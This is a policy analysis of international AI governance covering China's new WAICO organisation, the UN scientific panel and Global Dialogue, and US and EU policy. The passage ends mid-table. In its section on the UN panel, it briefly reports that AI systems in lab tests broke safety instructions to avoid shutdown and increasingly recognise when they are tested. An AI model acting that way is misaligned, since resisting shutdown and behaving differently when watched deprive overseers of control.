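The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a new intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. It is based on a treaty, so it is more formal than the GGI or any of China's AI action plans. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and by early November Chinese officials counted 38 founding members, although the organisation had hardly started work. UN bodies already do much of what China wants WAICO to do, particularly training.

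### From Li Qiang's proposal to the signing

Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China had not yet released details of a charter.

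Xi promoted the organisation at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju on 1 November 2025 as a way to make AI a public good for the international community. Trump had already left South Korea. The audience was not especially receptive, since only six of APEC's 21 members, including China, are among the first 37 signatories. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes the meeting in its account of the preparations. In June 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the project as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

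Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in July. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended but was not a signatory.

The next day, the state news agency Xinhua ran the headline *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). "First" seems fair for a treaty-based organisation devoted to AI, but "mankind" is an exaggeration, since the 29 countries that signed are about 15 percent of the UN's members. The conference that opened that day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of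 those delegations did not sign.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 3 November officials were citing a total of 38, but they do not seem to have named the extra country.

### What members have agreed to

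*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows technical standards in China, is the fullest outside account of the agreement. By its account, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may join. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so the UN and the United States could both become observers.

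WAICO has three priorities, according to SESEC:

1. Capacity-building, through policy exchanges, training, joint research and technical cooperation.
2. Matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and encouraging industrial cooperation and open-source projects.
3. Supporting the UN, including work on the Global Digital Compact and the 2030 development goals.

The second priority is the most unusual. A health ministry in Mozambique that wanted software to read chest X-rays could ask WAICO to find a developer. Whether the ministry got a good deal would depend on who else could bid. If nearly all the suppliers were Chinese, WAICO would work much like a trade office for Chinese companies.

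The RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, puts more weight on standards. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. According to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute expects WAICO to go further by coordinating rules on classifying the risks of large models, running a fund for training and computing power, and helping countries respond to cross-border AI attacks. The official summaries mention none of these additional roles, so they may reflect the institute's hopes more than the agreement itself.

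SESEC cites a copy of the agreement on Digital Watch's website, so the text is public. But the summaries from SESEC, the RCC and the Chinese foreign ministry leave out voting, funding and the conditions for the agreement to take effect. Voting and funding will largely determine how much control China has.

If each member has one vote and a simple majority is enough, 20 of the 38 members could outvote China. If the Council decides by consensus, any member can block a decision, whether it is China or a small country such as Lesotho. Votes might also depend on how much money each member contributes, as they do at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up with 56 other countries in 2015. China has about 26 percent of the votes there, and the biggest decisions need 75 percent, so China can veto them alone.

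UN dues are a rough guide to who might pay for WAICO. China contributes about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, and the other 36 countries on SESEC's list together contribute perhaps 6 percent. If WAICO used the same scale, China would pay about three-quarters of its costs. Even with equal votes, the other members might hesitate to oppose a country that paid most of the Secretariat's salaries.

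The WAICO agreement had presumably not taken effect before 6 November 2026, when China's legislature ratified it. Chinese officials say China was the first country to do so, and treaties of this kind normally take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them. The treaty creating the International Renewable Energy Agency, for instance, needed 25 ratifications, which took almost 18 months. Chinese officials had nevertheless been calling the WAICO signatories "founding members" since July.

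The agreement would bind members that ratify it, but the duties outsiders have described concern the organisation and its projects. The summaries include no ban on any type of AI and no test that developers must pass. A Chinese or Russian company could apparently release a model that helped people attack hospitals without putting its government in breach. It is unclear whether the Council could later adopt a ban or required test and bind members that voted against it.

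### Who is in and who is out

SESEC's list from August 2026 has 37 countries. It counts Russia as Asian.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
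| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

China is the only member whose companies build models close to the best in the world. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan and South Korea have not joined, nor has any member of the European Union. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have all spent heavily on AI, have not joined either.

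The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* highlights Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. That selection makes the group sound a little more like an anti-Western bloc than it is. Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa are large democracies that work closely with Western governments, and Kenya has long been an American security partner.

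India is the only one of the SCO's ten members that has not signed. It was also missing from the list of countries behind the SCO's AI declaration in Tianjin. India wants to speak for developing countries on AI itself and may see little reason to do so through an organisation in Shanghai. Thailand is also not among the 37, which is harder to explain. Its prime minister spoke at the July conference and welcomed Chinese help against online fraud, according to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its own report.

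SESEC cites a Chinese scientific exchange centre's estimate that these members have nearly half the world's territory and population. That estimate is generous, because the members have about 3.3 billion people, or roughly 40 percent of the world's population. More than two-fifths of them live in China.

WAICO's membership also looks small beside the 143 states that co-sponsored China's UN resolution on AI capacity-building. The comparison is a bit unfair, because co-sponsoring a resolution requires almost nothing of a government, while joining an organisation can require a vote in parliament and annual dues. Some governments may be waiting to see what WAICO does. But the gap suggests that a country's agreement with China about the digital divide is a poor guide to whether it will join a body based there.

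### What has happened since July 2026

Most of WAICO's activity so far has been legal and administrative. In August, according to SESEC, it was still settling its leadership and governance. On 3 November, an official at China's state planning agency said that China was working on WAICO's *shitihua yunxing* (roughly, "operating as an actual entity"), according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026).

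Three days later, China's legislature approved the agreement, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. The decision, as published by Xinhua, is one sentence long and does not include the agreement's text. Economic Daily praised China for acting within four months on a technology whose governance could not wait.

On 9 November, about two weeks after the Xiong'an forum closed, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun invited more countries to join WAICO. According to Xinhua, he said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. He did not mention a head, a budget or a date for the Council's first meeting.

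Russia followed on 18 November. According to the Russian state news site Vesti, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China. Acceptance usually has the same legal effect as ratification, but a government can give it without a parliamentary vote. The instruction to notify China suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined, a mostly clerical job that the UN Secretary-General does for many other treaties.

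Kazakhstan has made the most specific offer by another member: President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed hosting a WAICO office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global's summary. He also told the July conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI. There seems to be no public record yet of WAICO training anyone, matching a buyer with a supplier or issuing a guideline. That is normal for an organisation less than five months old, but any judgement of its usefulness has to rest on its plans.

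### Is it outside the UN, and does that matter?

In the GGI concept paper, China's foreign ministry denied that the initiative would create another framework outside the current international system. The ministry describes WAICO as an "independent" organisation, and Caixin Global places it outside the UN system. The World Health Organization also has its own members and budget, but it is a UN specialised agency, and a formal agreement ties its work to the UN's. None of the summaries mentions such an agreement for WAICO, though WAICO and the UN could still negotiate one.

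The two positions can be reconciled if "the current international system" means more than the UN, as it normally does. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, is outside the UN and has worked on AI principles since before ChatGPT existed. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart, aimed at developing countries, to the OECD-linked Global Partnership on AI. China, which does not belong to that partnership, can reasonably ask why a Western-led body outside the UN counts as useful cooperation while a Chinese-led one counts as duplication. Governments can join both bodies, as Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have done.

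China's main reply to the charge of duplication is that WAICO will support the UN, which is one of the organisation's three priorities. WAICO's agreement also follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Economic Daily adds that governance is badly fragmented, and repeats China's complaint that developing countries have too little representation. But every UN member can already take part in the UN's new dialogue on AI, so WAICO cannot give developing countries more formal representation than the UN does. And an organisation that includes about a fifth of the world's states adds to the fragmentation unless it takes over work from other bodies.

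Guterres was polite about WAICO at the July conference. He called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua, and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Chinese officials can take this as support, and his presence at the signing helped them. But with the phrase "natural development" he described WAICO's origins and said little about how it should relate to the UN. He then said that every nation needs "a seat at the table". All 193 UN members already have one at the UN, while WAICO offers one to any country that joins.

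He also described UN plans that closely resemble WAICO's first priority. According to Caixin Global's summary, he said more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN-initiated network for AI capacity-building, and the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. If Tanzania's government wanted to train 50 engineers to adapt language models to Swahili, for example, it could apply to the UN network, to WAICO or directly to China for some of the 5,000 training places Xi has promised. Chinese officials have not made clear whether WAICO will manage any of those places.

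Having three possible sources of help might be good for Tanzania. If one is slow or attaches unwelcome conditions, the government can try another, and training more engineers would still be useful. But officials have to deal with all three, and a ministry with two AI specialists would struggle to follow another organisation's meetings and reports. WAICO could reduce this burden by using the UN's application forms and sharing its list of courses, which would support the UN more than another declaration would.

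Duplication could do more damage in technical standards. China's 2025 action plan relied on existing bodies for standards, including the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. WAICO would be useful if it helped Cambodia and Togo adopt those bodies' standards, but if it wrote competing ones, a company that sells medical AI in both Kenya and Germany might have to test its product twice.

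SESEC's main doubt concerns this second possibility. Most members have limited technical capacity, so it is unclear whether WAICO's open structure will produce "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". Even without coercion, Chinese engineers could write most of the drafts because other members had few people to send, and ministries might then buy the Chinese products that already met the standard. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have enough expertise to object, but the weight of their objections would depend on the voting rules.

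Some Chinese commentary makes it harder to believe that WAICO merely supplements the UN. The research institute whose analysis PolicyCN summarises describes two divergent paths for AI governance, one anchored in WAICO and the other led by the United States. If that is right, WAICO is doing more than helping the UN. However, the institute is not the government, and it also lists areas where the two sides could work together, including preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons.

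Governments that stayed out of WAICO have said little about it publicly. The United States told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI, which applies as much to the UN's own efforts as to WAICO. European governments mostly favour a UN role, so they would be more likely to object that WAICO duplicates the UN. Their absence does not prove that they hold this view, since they could also dislike the host or the other members.

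WAICO would duplicate the UN least if it did something the UN does not, such as testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities. When Li proposed the organization in 2025, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called for an international consortium on emerging risks at the same conference, according to Outlook Business. WAICO is poorly placed to become that consortium. Its stated aims include reducing risks, but none of its three priorities is about testing. The United States, whose companies build many of the most capable models, has not joined.

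## How do the UN, US and EU approaches to AI differ from China's?

The UN work that WAICO might duplicate began on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly created a scientific panel to review the evidence on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China and the European Union support both, and the EU also has a binding AI law. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members and rejects global governance of AI.

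Neither UN body can bind a state or a company. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) also limits both to non-military matters, so they cannot take up China's call to keep weapons under human control.

### The scientific panel

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. No country may have more than two members, and the United States, China and Germany each have two. Candidates must disclose financial and other interests that could bias them. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

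The Assembly asked for one report a year that summarises existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel cannot inspect a laboratory, demand a company's data or order a test, but it has the advantage of controlling its own text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had full discretion over what went into its preliminary report, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

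In that report, published in July 2026, the panel found that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel expected AI agents to soon handle jobs lasting days or weeks. By December, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

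The panel's figures support China's argument that most states have little influence over AI, although China is one of the two that have a great deal. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 percent, and all other countries together have about 10 percent. Most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

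More worryingly, the panel says there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so an agent that stops on command during a test might not do so in actual use.

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they make rules, but it may arrive too late to be useful. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs still made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. In its November brief on capacity-building, the panel came closer to giving advice, suggesting that countries consider adapting existing models.

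### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. With so many people and only two days, there was little room for negotiation. The chairs apologised to delegations that had not had time to speak, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

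During the preparations, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on capacity-building is therefore close to what governments in general say they want. Who sets the agenda also matters, because researchers and charities would probably have chosen a different one.

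The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging in four areas, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies:

1. AI could do a lot of good if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
3. Developers and governments must respect human rights throughout, and protect children in particular.
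4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to the first three. The four do not include human control, although the Assembly had put human oversight on the Dialogue's list of topics. The summary is the co-chairs' own, so no government has to accept it.

The task will be harder at the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These would not be binding either, but governments would have to negotiate them. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution provides for a Dialogue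 every year but names venues only for 2026 and 2027.

### How the United States voted, and why

The Assembly adopted the resolution creating the two bodies without a vote, so the United States did not vote against it. The United States could have requested a vote. Its delegate requested one the same morning on a text about cooperation with a group of post-Soviet states, and cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

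The United States spoke against multilateral AI governance at the Security Council that September, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts. On 12 February 2026, it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. They were approved 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian expert. The American delegate objected to the panel itself, calling it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's representative wanted the panel to make capacity-building a core issue.

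Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the fullest account of the American position later that month in New Delhi. Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local to suit the needs of particular people. He also argued that rules aimed at speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety could make tyranny easier. He complained that the UN Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

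The point about established companies is fair, since a large firm can absorb the cost of a safety test more easily than a start-up can. But local rules offer little protection against a dangerous model released abroad. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, partly acknowledged this in June. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), he said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. It had not yet decided how to do so.

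Distrust of China is another reason. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Nextgov, the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A UN body in which China has a vote and the support of many other members is unlikely to ease that concern.

The United States still went to Geneva, but it sent an adviser rather than a minister. Katie Strickland, from Kratsios's office, told the Dialogue that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security "agile enough" to keep up. She reasoned that companies, unlike governments, know the state of the technology.

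The United States also has its own international projects. Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after a meeting in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. The European Union and Kazakhstan both joined at that meeting. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so it evidently sees no need to choose between the two. Kratsios announced loans and grants to help developing countries buy American AI, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help them use it. The United States is therefore competing with China's training programmes while rejecting the UN framework that China wants for them.

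### Chip controls and the accord of September 2026

The export controls on chips are legally binding, unlike most American policy on AI. They restrict who can buy the most powerful hardware but place few limits on what an American developer may build. Kratsios has divided the world into "countries of concern", such as China, and "everyone else", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief*. The Trump administration wants to sell freely to the second group. In 2025 it repealed the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which had sorted countries into tiers and limited exports even to friendly ones such as India.

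Kratsios favoured narrower controls for China. Kharon, a company that tracks trade restrictions, reported that he worried about large runs to train sophisticated models but was not very worried about a Chinese app using a few chips to answer its users' questions. Later, in December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to tighten access again. China objects to the controls altogether.

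The main federal measures for AI developers are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release, and explicitly rules out a licence requirement. On 29 September, Trump and six companies agreed on a safety accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They promised independent audits and "robust internal controls", including monitoring of what their models can do.

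The voluntary safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies covers oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also covers protection against models entering systems they should not, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

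These dates make the accord easier to check than anything in China's GGI texts. By New Year, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. It is harder to know whether the auditors will publish what they find and whether a company that fails an audit will delay a release. Because the accord is only "morally binding", no court can order a company to do so. A company that lied about its audits might still face legal action under American consumer law, which forbids deceptive claims.

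Some states go further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Congress had not passed the proposal by July.

### The European Union

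The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the law normally identifies by the computing power used in training, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine any developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law applies to any company that sells in the EU, so a Chinese developer has the same duties there as a French one.

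The EU has also slowed down, and in 2026 it postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note. Systems that screen job applicants or rank emergency patients will now have to comply from December 2027. American officials had been pressing for less regulation, and Helberg warned in Brussels in April that the rules were driving American companies away.

The EU asks for much less abroad than it requires at home. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola, the EU's representative in Geneva, called for independent science, respect for human rights, and a role for companies, researchers and civic groups. He warned of a "race to the bottom" and wanted countries to share information quickly about the most advanced AI. He did not propose a global treaty or ask others to copy the AI Act. The Dutch minister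 said at the same meeting that compatible rules do "not mean one rulebook for the world". This is similar to the position of China, which also wants respect for differences between national policies.

### The four approaches compared

China's international texts put no specific duties on developers, but its domestic law does. Companies that offer chatbots to the public in China must register them and pass a security assessment, which covers political content and other harms. They must also label AI-generated material. The table includes these rules because it would be unfair to compare Europe's laws only with China's diplomacy.

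| | UN panel and Dialogue | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should decide? | Governments, after hearing from companies, scientists and civic groups | Each country for itself, with industry as a partner | EU lawmakers at home; governments abroad, with outsiders closely involved | All states as equals |
| In which body? | The General Assembly and the Dialogue | No global body; bilateral deals and groups of partners | EU institutions at home; the UN and groups such as the G7 abroad | Mainly the UN, with WAICO alongside it |
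| Which risks come first? | No agreed order; governments stress unequal capacity | Losing the technological lead, cyberattacks, overregulation | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Exclusion from the technology, misuse, loss of control |
| What must developers do? | Nothing | Obey export controls and state laws; six companies have promised controls and audits | Document models, test the most capable ones, avoid banned uses | Nothing specific under the GGI; register and label at home |
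| Is it binding? | No | Export controls and state laws are; the accord is not | Yes, for anyone selling in the EU | Domestic law is; the GGI is not |

None of the four has a rule that would bind AI developers everywhere. The United States does not want one. China says it wants a global framework but has not proposed duties for developers under it. The EU imposes such duties, but only in its own market. If a company in a country with no AI law published a dangerous model for free and sold nothing in Europe, it might break none of these rules.

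### What they mean by human control

Hardly any government argues against human control of AI, but China, the US and the EU do not all mean the same thing by it. The principle has appeared in China's texts since 2023, and Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions. The EU has written human oversight into law.

The EU defines human control most precisely. For example, if a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, the AI Act requires the developer to design the system so that a trained person can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. A regulator can check whether a particular person has this control over a particular system. But this duty has been postponed until December 2027, and the Act does not cover military systems.

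China's demand is broader than the European rule because it covers all AI, but it is much harder to enforce because it leaves open who should be in control. For example, a hospital's AI system could formally comply even if nobody in the hospital could overrule it.

In the United States, the question is partly whether the company or the government controls the system. Under the September accord, companies promise to keep their own models under control. But in a June 2026 memorandum on national security, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. A developer that refused to let its model choose targets might think it was protecting human control, but the Pentagon could answer that its officers also provide human control and should make the decision.

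The scientific panel's findings raise a problem for all these approaches. A doctor's power to stop a system offers little protection if the system can ignore the command, or if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. Governments can require human control by law, but engineers do not yet know how to guarantee it for the most autonomous agents. This is perhaps the best argument for cooperation on research, since American, European and Chinese hospitals would all need the same solution. The panel can report on such research but has no mandate to conduct it.

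### Sovereignty, people and a seat at the table

"Sovereignty" is a more confusing term than "human control" because every side claims it. The American delegate who opposed the UN panel began with the words "with sovereignty in mind". Kratsios uses "real AI sovereignty" to mean that a country owns and uses the best technology within its borders without waiting to build everything itself. He considers American technology the best. Viola wanted a "sovereign AI ecosystem" for Europe, mainly meaning more European computing power. China's idea of digital sovereignty puts more weight on keeping other governments out.

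A minister in Ghana could agree with all three, but the differences would matter when she had to choose a supplier. Kratsios promised that American systems would come without "embedded political orthodoxies" and that buyers could keep sensitive data in their own country. Chinese officials also promise independence. But recent American policy gives her a reason for caution. In a July article listed by Tanner and colleagues, Kerry argued that the administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged its hopes of exporting American AI.

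The EU calls its approach to AI "human-centric", and China calls its own "people-centred". Viola tied the European phrase to international human rights law and to the dignity and freedoms of individuals, who can use those rights against their own governments. China's phrase instead refers to the welfare of the people as a whole, so it could be compatible with police using AI to track protesters. European officials would have to ask what law allowed such tracking and whether it was proportionate.

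"Inclusive" also has two meanings. China normally uses it to mean that all states take part, especially developing ones. The EU uses it to mean that companies, scientists and charities take part too. The General Assembly satisfied both sides by opening the Dialogue's discussions to all these groups. But it chose consultations between governments for the "common understandings" due in 2027, and other groups can only send in their views.

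## Does the initiative reform the existing order or build a rival to it?

Most of the GGI can fairly be described as reform, because China wants to keep the UN and the other main international institutions. But China also wants to change some of the principles those institutions apply, especially on human rights, and it is founding new organisations alongside them. China's argument that developing countries have too little say is strong for the Security Council and more complicated for the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

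### Who supports the GGI

In June 2026 Wang Yi said that nearly 160 countries and international organisations supported the GGI and that more than 60 countries had joined the Group of Friends of Global Governance, according to *GGI receives broad, positive response from international community* (2026), on a Chinese state news portal. The first figure is hard to check because it combines countries with organisations, and Chinese officials do not seem to have published a list or explained what counts as support. They might count a president's polite remark after a meeting with Xi.

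Beeson (2026), a scholar fairly sympathetic to Chinese ideas, wrote a month later that political leaders had "studiously ignored" the initiative. He and Wang could both be right, since a government can welcome the GGI in a joint statement and then do nothing about it.

China launched the Group of Friends of Global Governance at the UN in New York on 9 December 2025 with 43 members. *Group of Friends of Global Governance launched at UN*, published by Friends of Socialist China, a campaign website that supports Beijing, reprints the founding statement and the full membership list. The group has 21 members from Africa, 15 from Asia, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, two from the Pacific and one from Europe (Belarus). North Korea and Turkmenistan belong, but so do democracies such as Mongolia and Senegal.

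The larger powers are mostly missing. China was the only G20 country among the founders, and only China and Iran joined from the 11 BRICS members. The United States, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and every EU country were absent. The later members' names are hard to find, so a few of these countries may have joined since. Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa all signed the WAICO agreement, so staying out does not necessarily mean opposing China.

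So far the group has mainly held meetings and issued statements. It has branches in Geneva and Vienna, which both host UN offices. The Vienna branch, launched in April 2026, praised the GGI's progress on the initiative's first anniversary, according to Xinhua's *Vienna's Group of Friends of Global Governance reaffirms support* (2026). In October, China read out a joint statement at the General Assembly in which the group rejected double standards in applying international law. Xinhua's *Group of Friends of Global Governance calls for respect* (2026) reports that the members also wanted international law to keep up with technology and named AI among the fields that need stronger governance. The statement goes slightly further than China's June white paper, which left AI off its list of domains that need law, but the group did not propose a law.

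Joining commits a government to very little. A member does not have to pay anything, change a law or vote with China. In their May 2026 communiqué, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the members "welcome" the GGI, "appreciate" its aims and "call on" the international community to act. The firmest promise in the founding statement is to deepen "dialogue and coordination".

Wang's summary of what the members agreed goes a little further than their communiqué. In *Wang Yi on Consensus of the Group of Friends of Global Governance* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he says all the members support "the democratization of international relations", a phrase missing from the communiqué. Chinese officials use the phrase to mean a more equal say for states, whether or not they are democracies.

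### China's case for reform from within

China's State Council Information Office says that the current system does not need to be "dismantled and rebuilt in full" or replaced entirely. It points to China's record as a UN member. China's share of the UN's regular budget rose from under 1 percent in 2000 to over 20 percent in 2025, and the country has sent more than 50,000 peacekeepers on UN missions. China has also said it will not seek new special treatment as a developing country in World Trade Organization negotiations.

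Chatham House largely accepts this account, writing that Beijing wants to reshape the system and is not proposing an alternative to the UN. China has good reasons to keep the UN, including its veto. While the United States withdraws from international bodies, China can present itself as the more loyal member simply by staying.

Kewalramani, in *China's Vision for World Order*, calls China a "selective revisionist" that keeps institutions but redefines the norms they work by. This seems more accurate than calling it either a reformer or a rival. The UN Human Rights Council, for example, could keep the same members and stay in Geneva but spend more time on development and less on political prisoners. That change might make a large difference to a prisoner's family even though nobody had created a rival institution.

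*What leadership for global stability?* (2026), from the French research institute IDDRI, points out that China is also creating new organisations on subjects it promotes within the UN system. One is the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, which formally began operating in 2025, less than five months after a signing ceremony with 33 countries. China describes it as a complement to courts and arbitration. But it may appeal to governments that dislike being judged, because a mediator helps the parties reach an agreement and cannot rule against one of them. According to China Policy's *PRC releases white paper on global governance*, China's white paper urges states to avoid duplicating institutions, and critics could accuse China of doing so with WAICO.

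China has sometimes built a new institution after failing to get enough say in an old one. It created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank partly because it was dissatisfied with its voting power at the IMF and World Bank, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Governments that block reform of existing institutions may therefore be encouraging the rival institutions they fear.

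### Are developing countries underrepresented?

In the Security Council, they clearly are. The UN divides its members into five regional groups for elections:

| Regional group | UN members | Permanent seats | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 0 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 1 (China) | 2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 (Russia) | 1 |
| Western Europe and others, including the US | 29 | 3 (France, UK, US) | 2 |

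Africa and Latin America together have 87 UN member states but no permanent seat on the Security Council. Elected Council members serve two-year terms and have no veto. Guy Ryder made a similar point in Xiong'an, according to Xinhua, which quoted him as saying that the system was designed "without giving developing countries sufficient weight".

China supports a larger role for developing countries on the UN Security Council, but in the white paper it does not promise anyone a new permanent seat or veto, and it has not backed the bids of India or Japan. China is the only permanent member that could still be counted as a developing country, a designation the US State Department called "inappropriate" in May 2026. China's average income was close to the World Bank's high-income threshold in 2025, although more than 300 million of its people live on less than $8.30 a day.

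At the IMF, a country's votes depend mainly on its quota, the amount it pays in, which should roughly reflect its place in the world economy. Emerging and developing economies produce 60 percent of world output but have only 40 percent of the votes, according to *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, by Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques. The Congressional Research Service finds that China has the largest gap of any member between its share of output and its share of votes.

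The 60 percent figure adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, and the picture changes without that adjustment. These figures are approximate:

| | World output at market exchange rates | World output adjusted for prices | IMF votes |
|---|---|---|---|
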